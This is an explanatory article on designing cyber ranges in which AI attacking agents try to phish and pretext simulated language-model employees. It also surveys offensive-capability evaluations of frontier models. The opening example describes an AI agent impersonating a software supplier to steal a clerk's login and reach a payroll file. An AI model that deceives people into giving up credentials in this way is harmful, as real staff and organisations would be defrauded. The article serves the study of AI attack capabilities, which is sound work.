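# Language-model employees as social-engineering targets in cyber ranges

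## Cyber ranges, social engineering and simulated employees

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines that resembles an organisation's systems, where people can run and observe attacks without harming anyone. People use ranges to train defenders and test security products, and researchers now also use them to find out how much of an attack an AI system can carry out by itself. Social engineering is the part of an attack that targets people, persuading them to hand over a password, open a file or change a setting. Some ranges now include simulated employees, each played by a language model, that an attacker can try to persuade.

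In a hypothetical exercise, a made-up company has a website, a mail server, a file server and an accounts clerk. The AI system under test, the attacking agent, starts outside the company with a mailbox and an instruction to obtain last quarter's payroll file. The agent reads the website and learns the clerk's name and which firm maintains the accounting software. It emails the clerk, posing as that firm, with a link to a page for confirming the login. The clerk replies, asking why nobody mentioned a change. The agent apologises and says the work was brought forward by a week. The clerk then enters a username and password on the page, and the agent uses them to log in to the file server, where it finds the payroll file.

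The clerk in this run is a simulated employee, a language model that acts as a member of staff inside the range and has a role, a memory, accounts and tools. The underlying model is called the simulator model, and the same one may play everybody in the company. The designers make it act as a clerk by telling it to follow a persona, a written description of the employee's job, knowledge, character and caution. The agent's first email is phishing, a deceptive message meant to get a click, a credential or another harmful action from the recipient. The exchange that follows is pretexting, which is deception through an invented identity or situation, often over several messages. Once the login works, the agent has a foothold, its first working access inside the network. The run is an end-to-end success if the agent then completes every remaining step and reaches the payroll file.

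Credulity is the probability that a given employee does what a given deceptive message asks. If the designers send the clerk the same email a hundred times, resetting the clerk before each trial, and the clerk gives up the login in thirty trials, the clerk's credulity towards that email is about 0.3. It might be 0.02 towards a clumsier email. Credulity therefore depends on both the employee and the message, which strongly affects what a test can show.

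### Ranges with nobody to deceive

Many tests of attacking agents include no simulated employees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, reports results on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Because the Institute had given the model network access, it concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained".

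In what security testers call an assumed breach, the attacker receives a foothold at the start and has nobody to deceive. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) evaluates language models as attackers from this starting point, on the premise that attackers will get into internal networks and organisations need to know how much damage they could do there. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which puts AI attackers and AI defenders on the same network, also gives the attacking agent an entry point and a set of objectives. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026) reviews test networks for factories and power grids and finds that most support single attacks, or attacks that never leave the industrial machinery. One testbed in the review, from 2021, assumes that the attacker already has a foothold.

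How much these tests leave out depends on how often real intruders get in by deceiving someone. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, exploited software vulnerabilities account for 31% of initial access, phishing for 16% and pretexting for 6%. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that 32% of intrusions in 2025 began with an exploit, 11% with voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, and 6% with email phishing. The two reports use cases from different contributors, so the gap between their phishing figures probably means little.

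Software flaws are the most common entry route in both datasets, and a range without people can test that route. But voice phishing was the second most common in Mandiant's cases, and Kutscher describes groups that target IT help desks to get around multifactor authentication, the extra check that protects an account when a password leaks. An agent can attempt this only if the range has somebody at the help desk.

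Leaving the deception out also changes the stages after it. The agent in the example had to work out who handles the accounts, choose a sender the clerk would trust and keep its story consistent when questioned. After that, it was limited to what the clerk's login could open, and the clerk might still have had second thoughts and reported the email. An agent that starts from a foothold the testers chose faces none of this. Its score covers only the later part of an attack, and the testers cannot extend it to the whole attack without guessing how the earlier part would have gone.

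### Scripted users

Researchers put simulated people on cyber ranges more than a decade before language models could play them. In *Unbelievable Agents for Large Scale Security Simulation*, Lin, Blythe and colleagues (2010) at the University of Southern California wrote that human error arguably accounts for more than half of all security vulnerabilities, and that few frameworks for testing secure systems took people into account. Their design gave each agent goals, beliefs and a "cognitive state" that included tiredness, stress and technical competence. A tired or stressed agent would be more likely to ignore a warning or switch off security software. They also considered an employee who complies too readily with anyone claiming to be from IT. They called the agents "unbelievable" because the agents were not meant to converse with humans, and had to act like people only in the ways that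 affect security. This let the designers leave language out.

Blythe, Botello and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans*, described a working system in which each agent operated real Windows software on a virtual machine through its mouse and keyboard controls. In the main scenario, a team of workers looked up facts on websites and entered them in a shared spreadsheet, took breaks when their fatigue passed a threshold, and called IT support when values changed unexpectedly. The experimenters could measure an attack by the work it prevented. When they disabled half of the websites, the team completed an average of 6 out of 10 goals if each fact had one source, and 9.5 if it had three, because the agents could change their plans.

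That scenario also includes a phishing attack, which catches one worker visiting a website and corrupts the team's data. But the attack is part of the storyline, and the worker could not have judged a message on its merits because the agents could not parse text. When one agent emailed another, a real email crossed the network under test, while a separate message on an auxiliary network carried the meaning in a form the software could process. An outsider's email would have arrived without that second message, so its wording could not have affected the outcome.

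Work on human error continued at the same university with DASH (*Deter Agents Simulating Humans*), a project of the USC Information Sciences Institute that builds cognitive models of people to predict how much a security measure is worth. According to the documentation of DETERLab, a testbed for security experiments, DASH has a library of agents for end users, attackers and defenders, and the platform can reproduce known biases in human reasoning such as confirmation bias. Blythe, Kothari and Smith (2016) proposed using DASH models, which combine instinctive and thoughtful behaviour, to study what makes people susceptible to phishing. This work represented the victim's decision with a parameterised model rather than having the simulated victim read the attacker's words.

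Other builders of simulated employees mainly wanted them to generate activity. GHOSTS, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, fills the network of a military exercise with what its developers call non-player characters, after the computer-controlled figures in games. Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (*GHOSTS in the Machine*, 2018) wanted trainees to see no appreciable difference between human and automated activity. The characters browse the web, run commands, write office documents and email one another. Each machine follows a preconfigured script of tasks and durations, which the Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* calls a timeline. In a series of three two-week exercises for military cyber teams, about 100 characters carried out roughly 1.65 million timeline operations. If the scenario required a user to do something harmful, the staff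 sent that user's machine a new configuration, and to the trainees it looked as though a person at the machine had done it.

The trainees rated the exercises as highly realistic, although only 22 of the 62 returned the survey. They were also judging how the network looked to a defender. The staff decided when a character did something dangerous, so the exercises did not depend on whether a character would fall for a well-written email.

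Products that detect intrusions also need background activity to learn what is normal on a network. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* reports a trial of such products (2022), most of which had to learn for several weeks before they could flag anything abnormal. The researchers had to make their deliberately vulnerable machines log in and out like all the others so that they wouldn't stand out.

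*Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues at Airbus, 2021) describes a simulated user that is also meant to look real to attackers. An intruder who finds no mail or documents on a workstation has a strong sign that nobody works there, and some malware checks for human mouse movements before it does anything. The simulated user therefore operates the machine from outside, through its keyboard, mouse and screen, with random delays and slightly crooked mouse movements. To fill the mailboxes, the team adapted GPT-2, an early language model, with a collection of 35,000 emails. Only about 20% of its output was usable after small corrections, so a person still had to pick and edit the messages. The team left replying to emails for later work.

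Even scripted activity of this quality was rare. According to *PHASE* (2025), a study of how to measure the realism of simulated users, only about 8% of surveyed cyber ranges make realistic traffic a priority. Scripts are still in use. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform that links several ranges, trainers set in advance the number of simulated users and what each one does and when. These users can respond to social engineering, but only according to a predefined profile, such as a basic or an advanced IT user.

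### Inhabited networks and deceivable targets

Language models let simulated employees reply to messages that nobody had foreseen, which earlier designers could not achieve. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Joon Sung Park recalls that the field had given up on believable simulated people about ten years earlier because the problem was too hard. Park and colleagues then used language models to populate a small virtual town. When they suggested to one character that she plan a Valentine's party, she invited others without a script, and many of them came to the right place at the right time. A simulated clerk that runs on a language model can likewise read an email that an attacking agent has just written, notice something odd and ask about it.

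Designers have put this ability to two different uses. The first is to make a network look inhabited by generating behaviour for somebody to observe, as GHOSTS did, but with better-written text. Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2024) built decoys for real intruders, using language-model personas whose plausible daily activity should keep an attacker busy for longer while defenders watch. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (2025) continues in that direction with honeypots, which are systems that exist to attract attackers. In *Chimera* (2025), a small group of language-model agents plays each employee, with a terminal, a browser and files to work on, and some of the employees are secretly malicious insiders.

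The other use is to give an attacker someone to deceive. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), one language model poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to get information from another, which plays the victim. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), language models take the place of correspondents in the email archive of the American energy company Enron, and attackers write to them from their colleagues' hijacked accounts. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark for agents that carry out attacks, also has simulated employees who respond to social engineering.

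A simulated employee can work well as a background user but badly as a target for deception. A background user succeeds if an observer takes its activity for human. It doesn't matter if it would give its password to any stranger, because no one will ask for it. A target has to refuse and comply roughly as a person in that job would, and for the same reasons, so that a better lie works more often than a worse one. Convincing emails and sensible working hours are not evidence that it does. When the makers of a range describe their simulated staff as realistic, it is therefore worth asking whether they checked the background activity, the responses to deception, or both.

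### The designer's share of the result

Suppose the attacking agent in the opening example may send one email and always reaches the payroll file once it has the clerk's login. If the clerk's credulity towards that email is 0.6, the agent's end-to-end success rate is 60%. If the designers then add to the persona that the clerk phones the supplier before entering a password anywhere, credulity might fall to 0.05, and the success rate would fall to 5% even though the agent and its email are unchanged. The central difficulty with simulated employees is that the success rate depends both on how well the agent deceives and on how easy to deceive the designers have made the target, and the rate alone does not separate the two.

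Designers decide how hard any range is, for instance by choosing which server lacks security updates. Even so, an exploit that works on that server should also work on a vulnerable server in a company, because both run the same software. A simulated clerk and a human clerk have no such common part, so designers can only find out whether they respond alike to the same email by comparing the two.

The difficulty remains if designers leave caution out of the persona, because the simulator model then supplies some level of caution from its own training. Choosing the model therefore sets that level, usually without the designers knowing what it is. Adding more staff may not help much either. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that if simulated users all do a task in the same way, an attack on that way of working will catch all of them or none. Their remedy was to make the agents differ. A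 company whose entire staff runs on one simulator model faces a similar risk that employees will all fall for the same message or all resist it. Forty personas with different names and job titles may then give the tester far fewer than forty independent targets.

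## Choosing how people are represented in the range

A tester has four options for representing an organisation's people. An assumed breach leaves them out. Scripted responders react to the agent's messages by fixed rules. Language-model employees read each message and write their own replies. Human participants can also agree to be the targets. The best choice depends on what the tester wants to claim afterwards.

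If an agent breaches a simulated firm through a flaw in the web server, it deceives nobody, so the range needs no simulated people. If it gets in by deceiving an accounts clerk, whether this shows that it could breach a real firm unaided depends on how suspicious the simulated clerk is. A success is good evidence if the clerk is at least as suspicious as real clerks, even if nobody knows how often real clerks comply, but it is very weak evidence if the clerk trusts everybody. A test meant to show that an agent cannot get in by deception needs a clerk at least as trusting as a real one, since an agent that fails against an unusually wary clerk may still succeed elsewhere. Estimating how often the agent would get in requires a clerk about as credulous as real ones, which is much harder to arrange.

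The claim that an agent writes better lures than the previous one requires a clerk who responds to what the messages say and falls more often for those that people would find more convincing. A clerk who falls for whichever email is longest would reward an agent for writing long emails. The clerk's overall credulity matters less for this claim, but if the clerk complies with almost every message, a better lure cannot succeed noticeably more often. An assumed breach cannot support the claim because it contains no lure.

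### Assumed breach

Cato Networks, a security company, ran a test of this kind with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, Cato connected the models to its own harness, the software that gives a model tools and context and steers its work. The agent received an attack machine outside the network, the target's public internet address and a set of low-level login credentials, described as phished. It had to discover the rest, including the type of server and the layout of the internal network. Across six scenarios, the agent completed the attack and gained administrator rights over the whole domain, in as little as 40 minutes.

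CyberScoop calls these complete end-to-end attack chains, but they were complete only from the login onwards, because the agent did no phishing. The result is evidence of what can happen after an employee gives a password away, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have obtained it.

That restriction is also the best argument for the method. The chance that an attack reaches its objective is the chance of gaining a foothold multiplied by the chance of finishing from there:

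P(objective) = P(foothold) × P(objective | foothold)

An assumed breach measures only what happens after the attacker has a login. Suppose an agent that starts with the clerk's login reaches the payroll file in 80% of runs. If the agent first had to get that login with a single email to the clerk, the whole attack would succeed 1.6% of the time if the email had a 0.02 probability of working, and 24% of the time if the probability were 0.3. A tester with no evidence about real clerks has no grounds for preferring either figure. A tester who put a simulated clerk in the range anyway would be multiplying a measured number by an invented one and reporting only the product. Without a trustworthy model of the human, an assumed breach is the more honest choice because it keeps the measured number separate. Readers can then supply their own estimate of the email's chance of working and revise it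 when better data on people appear.

In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not include deceiving staff in its range tests. Asked during the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* whether the Institute tests if models can trick users out of their credentials, Ghanem (2025) replied that its ranges assumed initial access, because attackers have many ways to get it and the Institute wanted to know what a model could do next. The Institute also did not evaluate whether an agent could exploit users once inside the network.

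The Institute does not mention simulated staff in its later statements on Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Opus 5, so there is no sign of a change. In the Mythos 5 statement, which Anthropic reproduced in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), the Institute explains that it gives the agent a starting point and that nobody acts on the detections the range records.

Leaving people out of a range makes it easier to see what the technical defences do. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts. It never completed "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software on every machine, older protocols switched off and cryptographically signed traffic. Its best attempt reached step 22 of 23. If each run had also depended on whether a clerk believed an email, AISI would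 have needed many more runs to detect the difference between the two networks. The number of runs is limited. In the exercise behind its July 2026 incident, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, or about nine per model on each range.

An assumed breach has two weaknesses that a careful tester can reduce but not remove. First, the tester chooses the foothold, and an administrator's password would make the rest of the attack far easier than the ordinary login that phishing a clerk would usually yield. Cato's low-level credentials were therefore a sensible choice. Second, it leaves out the people who might notice the attack. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests of Claude Mythos Preview did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, and a range without simulated employees also has no one to raise the alarm.

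A third weakness, which cannot be fixed within the method, is that a model's score in an assumed breach does not reflect how well it writes lures. If the next model writes far better lures than the last, a tester who uses only assumed breaches could miss the improvement.

### Scripted responders

A scripted clerk might enter the password only if the email comes from an address resembling the software supplier's, names the product the company uses and links to a working copy of the login page. An agent passes if it has done its research and built the page. Every agent meets the same clerk, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it. Each reply costs almost nothing, and no one is harmed.

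The script can also ignore the message and comply at random, say 10% of the time. This makes credulity an explicit setting, so the tester can rerun the scenario at 2% and at 30% to show how much the result depends on it. None of the other representations lets a tester know the target's credulity exactly.

The *ACTING* training platform scripts its simulated users with preset profiles. Blue users behave harmlessly and respond to social engineering, red users carry out attacks such as phishing, and grey users create files or browse the web. After each action, the simulator sends a record to the component that reports to the trainer. Trainers can also change the users' timelines or behaviour during the exercise.

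That last feature suits a classroom, where an instructor may want to help trainees who are stuck or make things harder for others. It would be a problem in a comparison of AI agents, because two agents could face different employees without anyone reporting it. A tester who borrowed the design would have to freeze the settings, or at least log every change. The tester would also need to check the profiles against real staff, because the platform's designers built it to train people and leave systematic empirical evaluation to future work.

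Scripts are poorly suited to conversation. Whoever scripts the accounts clerk would have to foresee the agent's excuse about work brought forward by a week and decide in advance whether it is good enough. An agent will fail if its excuse is excellent but unforeseen, and may pass by putting every likely keyword into a clumsy email. Scripted responders are therefore a good test of whether the agent found the right person and facts, but not of whether it can persuade anybody.

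### Language-model employees

Only language-model employees can both answer a message that nobody foresaw and be reset so that a tester can run the conversation again hundreds of times. Tests of pretexting need both abilities, because much of the skill lies in what the attacker does after a suspicious reply. The attacking agent may apologise, change its story or write to a colleague instead, and the tester can see whether any of this works.

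Simulated employees are also the easiest to justify ethically among the representations that involve persuasion. Developers want to know what a model can do before they release it, which is when they know least about how it will behave. Letting such a model try its strongest deceptions on people would be hard to justify. It can try them on simulated employees without deceiving a real person, as long as the range is actually closed.

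Simulating an employee takes little computing compared with running the attacker. The AI Security Institute allows 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for each attempt on its ranges. A simulated clerk who handles 20 emails at 5,000 tokens each would add 100,000 tokens, or 0.1%. A whole office that works all day would use much more. The larger expense is probably the labour of writing the personas, connecting them to working accounts and checking their behaviour against that of real staff. It is tempting to skip the checking, because a range can look finished without it.

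Tests against language-model employees are moderately repeatable. The same clerk may answer the same email differently after a reset, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers learn little from one run. A company that provides the simulator model over the internet may also change or withdraw it, and then nobody can rerun the test against the same employees. Testers can avoid this by using a model they can store and run on their own machines.

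Making the simulated employees realistic is the difficult part. When two agents are compared using the same employees, employees who are somewhat too trusting of everybody do little harm to the ranking. But a bias towards one style of writing distorts the ranking, because it favours whichever agent writes that way.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, includes employees in its benchmark CyScenarioBench. For each scenario, the designers study a real incident and arrange the attacker's decisions and the conditions the attacker faced in an attack tree, which has the objective at the top and different ways of reaching it as branches. They label each step with the skills and conditions it requires. They then build a new network around the tree and keep it private, so that a model cannot succeed by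 remembering a published solution.

The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, such as writing code or adjusting the malicious part of a program. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and also tests planning and decisions. A campaign is a full attack with several possible routes, uncertainty and setbacks. Irregular also records how attempts fail, such as when a model loses track of what it has learned, takes the wrong branch or cannot recover from its own mistake.

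Simulated employees share the network with working websites, internal wikis and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Their security awareness varies with their role. To deceive them, the agent has to invent a believable pretext, time its messages, adjust when a target grows suspicious and keep its story consistent over several exchanges, possibly under more than one identity. Some scenarios also include recordings of simulated meetings, from which the agent must extract login credentials. These recordings test whether an agent can find a secret in speech, but Irregular describes no live calls, so they do not test the voice phishing that Mandiant found in many real intrusions.

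Early models had little success with these scenarios. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced what appears to be the same scenario suite, which no tested model had solved. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, records no completed scenario, although the model succeeded in about 80% of attempts at separate tasks in network attack and vulnerability research. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex reports that this model also completed none, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often identified a plausible way in but then failed to carry the attack through the later stages.

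Later models improved quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4-Thinking completed some scenarios, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 completed more of them at a lower cost per success. Neither post gives a number. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 and averaged 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison.

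Much of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra seems to be in reliability. If Irregular made the same number of attempts at each scenario, Sol succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the seven scenarios it solved at least once, and Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the nine it solved at least once.

Not every recent model does well. GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model that Irregular ran on its own machines, solved none of the challenges, although Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that it often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack. Anthropic runs nine of the challenges itself, with its safeguards switched off. The Opus 5 system card gives average solve rates of 47.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 33.7% for Claude Opus 5, 24.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures can't be compared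 directly with the OpenAI models' scores because Irregular used different sets of challenges.

It is impossible to tell how much of this progress involves deceiving anybody. A campaign has several routes, and an agent that gets in through a misconfigured server completes the scenario without writing to any employee. Irregular has not published how often the social-engineering steps succeeded, or how many of the solved scenarios needed one. Two of the nine challenges in Anthropic's subset are named "catfish" and "identity_crisis", which suggest impersonation, but Anthropic does not describe them. Irregular attributed the failures of GPT-5.2-Codex to difficulty sequencing and adapting its techniques over a long attack, which is weak evidence that the employees were not the main obstacle for that model.

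The employees are just as hard to assess. Irregular writes that their decisions reflect "observed human behavior in security research", but it does not name the research, report a comparison with people, or state whether a language model or a script controls the employees. It does acknowledge that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce the human factors of real organisations. The scores are good evidence that newer models can complete longer attacks in these scenarios, but not yet that they are better at fooling people.

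### Human participants

Only human participants can settle whether a person would believe the message. A researcher testing whether an agent's new lure works on accounts clerks can send it to accounts clerks who have agreed to take part, and does not have to justify a substitute for them. Every other representation that reacts to messages eventually needs this evidence, because a tester would check it against human click rates.

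Human participants are expensive, and researchers can't reset them between tests. A participant who spots the first deceptive email will look harder at the second, so each person gives roughly one response unaffected by earlier lures. Suppose one lure works on 10% of people and another on 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs nearly 700 people for each lure. Simulated employees could produce the same number of replies overnight, but 700 replies from one simulator model are not equivalent to one reply from each of 700 people.

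Participants have to give informed consent, but someone who expects deceptive emails is more alert than an employee in the middle of a working day. Researchers can ask for consent in general terms and explain the deception afterwards, which normally requires an ethics board's approval. They should also provide invented accounts so that nobody gives a real password to an AI agent, and have a person ready to stop a conversation that turns threatening. These precautions make the study safer but somewhat less realistic, because someone playing a clerk at an invented company has no real payroll to protect or manager to fear.

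The AI Security Institute's cyber team has reduced this kind of work. Ghanem explained in 2025 that another good randomised trial of spear phishing, which aims a message at a particular person, could still be valuable, but that the risk was well enough established for the team to focus elsewhere. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI systems can write messages that deceive people, but it does not help a tester who has to determine whether this year's model is better at it than last year's.

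### Matching the representation to the claim

A tester can start some runs of the same scenario from the clerk's login and others from a mailbox outside the company. If the agent reaches the payroll file in 80% of the runs that start with the login and 24% of those that start outside, readers can see how much the success rate falls when the agent must first gain a foothold. Readers who distrust the simulated clerk can discard the second figure and still use the first. When nobody has compared the simulated employees with real staff, the first figure should be the main result.

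Human participants and simulated employees also work well together. A tester can screen hundreds of lures on the simulated employees, then use the human participants only for the few comparisons that matter most.

| Claim the tester wants to support | Representation to use | Condition the test must meet | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an ordinary stolen login, the agent can take over this network | Assumed breach | The login gives no more access than deception would have yielded | Whether the agent could have obtained the login |
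| The agent can identify the right employee and a plausible pretext | Scripted responders | The tester fixes the rules in advance and hides them from the agent | Whether the message would persuade a person |
| The agent can breach a firm unaided | Language-model employees, or none if the agent gets in through a software flaw | The employees are at least as cautious as real staff | How often the agent would succeed |
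| The agent cannot breach a firm by deception | Language-model employees, then human participants | The employees are at least as credulous as real staff, and the agent gets enough time and attempts | Whether a better-equipped agent would succeed |
| The agent would breach a stated share of firms like this one | Language-model employees checked against human data | Their credulity matches that of real staff for the kinds of message the agent sends | Results for other firms and other kinds of message |
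| The agent writes better lures than the last one | Language-model employees for screening, human participants for confirmation | The employees rank messages as people do, and comply neither always nor never | How often either agent would breach a real firm |
| People in this job would act on this message | Human participants | They do the job in question and do not know when the message will come | What the agent could do with the access |
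| Any claim about a whole attack, with no evidence on how real staff would respond | Assumed breach, with the claim cut down to match | The tester states that the foothold was given | Everything before the foothold |

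## Building a simulated employee

A simulated employee consists of a language model and ordinary software connected to it. The software activates the employee, for instance when it is time to check the mail, and assembles the model's context, the text the model receives before it responds. The context contains the persona, some memory of earlier events and whatever has just arrived. The model responds with text or a tool call, which tells the software to carry out an operation such as opening a link. The software performs the operation on the employee's computer, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the employee has nothing left to do.

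### Simulator model

Designers can simulate an employee by giving a general model a persona or by training a dedicated model on records of human behaviour. *SimTrace* (2026), a study of simulated web users, finds both approaches in recent work. A persona requires no data about people, and a designer can change the employee in minutes. But developers train general models to be helpful assistants, and a model may keep some of an assistant's habits despite its persona. A dedicated model should have fewer of these habits because it learns from what people wrote and did. To train one for a range, however, designers would need records of how staff respond to mail and calls, which few companies would share.

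The choice of general model also affects how simulated employees behave. *Chimera* simulated the same technology company with three models and identical prompts. Employees run on GPT-4o communicated with one another about eight times as often as those run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those run on DeepSeek V3 stopped work at 22:47 on average, about three hours later than those run on GPT-4o, apparently because they kept revising documents without agreeing that the documents were finished. An attacking agent that messaged them at 22:00 would have reached them while they were still working. All three models are now old, but a tester can't assume that newer ones would behave alike.

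An employee can also consist of several agents. *Chimera* builds each employee from a "user" agent, which plans the work and assigns tasks, and an "assistant" agent, which carries them out with tools. Each employee writes a schedule for the day and revises the rest of it after talking to a colleague. Separating planning from tool use makes it easier to see which one failed, but it could distort a deception test. If the user agent reads a phishing email and tells the assistant agent only to log in to the new portal, the assistant may enter the password without having seen the odd sender address. The software should therefore pass on the original message with the task.

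### Persona

Designers can base a persona on a real person's email or invent one. Miao and colleagues, who simulate two real email archives in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, had GPT-5 read each person's messages and summarise them under ten headings, including duties, authority to approve requests, regular correspondents and small habits such as sign-offs. The sample profile in *Chimera* instead gives a programmer an age, a Myers-Briggs personality type, hobbies and a liking for working until about 20:00. Designers of an invented company have no archive, but they can still cover Miao and colleagues' headings. A clerk's authority to approve payments probably affects a deception more than the clerk's hobbies do.

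Describing a simulated employee's personality can bias a test of an attacking agent. A line such as "you trust people easily" would partly determine the result by making the employee easier to deceive. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* gives its victims personality traits because it studies how traits affect susceptibility. A warning biases the test the other way, by making the employee more cautious. When Miao and colleagues simulated phishing, their prompt told recipients that the sender's account might be compromised and that they should take particular care, which employees aren't normally told with each email.

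It is better for the persona to describe circumstances that could make a person careful or careless. A clerk, for example, might have taken a security course eight months ago, handle 60 invoices a day and have once been in trouble for delaying a payment. The simulator model still has to derive the clerk's decision from these facts, and may do so badly, but the designers have not dictated that decision. For the same reason, the persona should not mention a test or a cyber range.

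### Memory and knowledge

A simulated clerk without memory treats every email as a first contact. It can't notice that somebody else usually writes for the supplier, or that the sender's story has changed since yesterday, so an attacking agent doesn't need to be consistent. A clerk with perfect memory creates the opposite problem, because it can compare each message with every earlier one and may catch slips that most people would miss. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the simulated callers in *τ-Voice*, a test of AI customer-service agents on the telephone, remember everything and are more patient than real callers.

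A reasonable compromise is to keep recent messages in full and older ones as short notes, and to let the employee search the mailbox. Miao and colleagues found that a moderate history was enough for realistic email traffic and that more added little. They settled on 32 days for one archive and 60 for a quieter one. A deception that refers to last year's contract would need older records. After every run, the software must restore the mailbox and notes from a saved copy, or an employee who was deceived in one run will be forewarned in the next.

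A simulated employee's knowledge of the company also needs limits. Pramadi and colleagues planned their scripted users around a "knowledge horizon", which covers a user's role, what that person would realistically know, when they act and whom they deal with. An accounts clerk would know the team, the manager and the main suppliers, and would look up anyone else in the directory. An attacking agent that finds the name of the accounting software's maintenance firm on the website gains nothing if the clerk has never heard of the firm. But if the clerk knows every contractor's schedule, a story about unannounced maintenance fails at once. Designers can prevent contradictions by generating the website, directory, old mail and personas from one master record.

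Procedures can go in the model's context or in a document that the employee has to open. A rule in the context is present at every decision, so the employee may follow it more faithfully than human staff who read it once in their first week. If the rule is on the company's intranet instead, the employee may or may not look it up.

### Mailbox

The employee should read mail from a working mail server, roughly as a mail program would display it, with the sender's name and address, the subject, the text, the attachments and any banner that marks external mail. If the software passes on only the body, the employee cannot see the sender's address and becomes easier to deceive. The raw source might make the employee too suspicious, because it shows technical routing details and the true destination of every link, which few people check. It can also contain text that the sender hid from human readers.

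### Telephone calls

No published cyber range appears to have tested a simulated employee who answers the telephone, but the components exist in systems built for other purposes. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI caller that tried to extract secrets from 240 people, each playing a secretary at an invented company. Ray and colleagues simulate customers who phone an AI agent under test. A range would reverse the direction of the call, with the agent under test phoning a simulated employee.

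Figueiredo and colleagues combined a telephone service to carry the call, speech recognition to turn the other person's words into text, a language model to write the replies, and a synthetic voice to speak them. A simulated employee could use the same setup. Newer speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, can replace the last three components. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 among current models of this kind.

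Ray and colleagues tested three speech models, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on 278 customer-service tasks. The models completed 31–51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in writing. The speech models struggled most with authentication because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. Help desks also authenticate callers, so if a simulated technician mishears a staff number and turns the caller away, the tester may mistake a recognition error for caution. Newer models probably mishear less, but testers should still keep the audio of failed calls.

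The simulated customers in *τ-Voice* avoid this problem because they receive the agent's words as text. That shortcut would be a more serious limitation in a deception test, because an employee who reads a transcript can't notice that the caller sounds artificial or unlike the finance director, and an agent gains nothing by imitating the director's voice.

**Synthetic voice.** The employee's voice matters because a skilled caller listens for doubt. Ray and colleagues gave their customers seven voices with different accents, prompted them to say "um" and "uh", and added background noise and telephone compression. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) instead uses recordings of real people, on the grounds that the synthetic speech in most test sets lacks human hesitations and self-corrections. But recordings can't answer unforeseen questions, so a simulated employee has to use a synthetic voice.

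A long delay before each reply makes a conversation unnatural. Figueiredo and colleagues shortened it by sending each word to the synthetic voice as soon as the language model produced it. Ray and colleagues advanced a simulated clock in steps of 200 milliseconds, so the model playing the customer could take as long as it needed between steps. A range can't easily stop the clock, because a login code that lasts 30 seconds would expire while the call was paused. But 95% of the simulated customer's responses took about 1.5 seconds or less to compute, so a live call seems feasible.

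**Interruption.** People pause when they read out a password. Figueiredo and colleagues' system often mistook such a pause for the end of the answer, interrupted, and treated the incomplete answer as final. In a range, this could make an attack fail after the employee had agreed to help. The simulated customers in *τ-Voice* wait for one second of silence before they reply, and a language model checks every two seconds whether they should interrupt. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) extends this design by also timing interruptions according to how much of the agent's speech has played. A simulated employee needs the same information, because someone who interrupts a caller should not know how the sentence would have ended.

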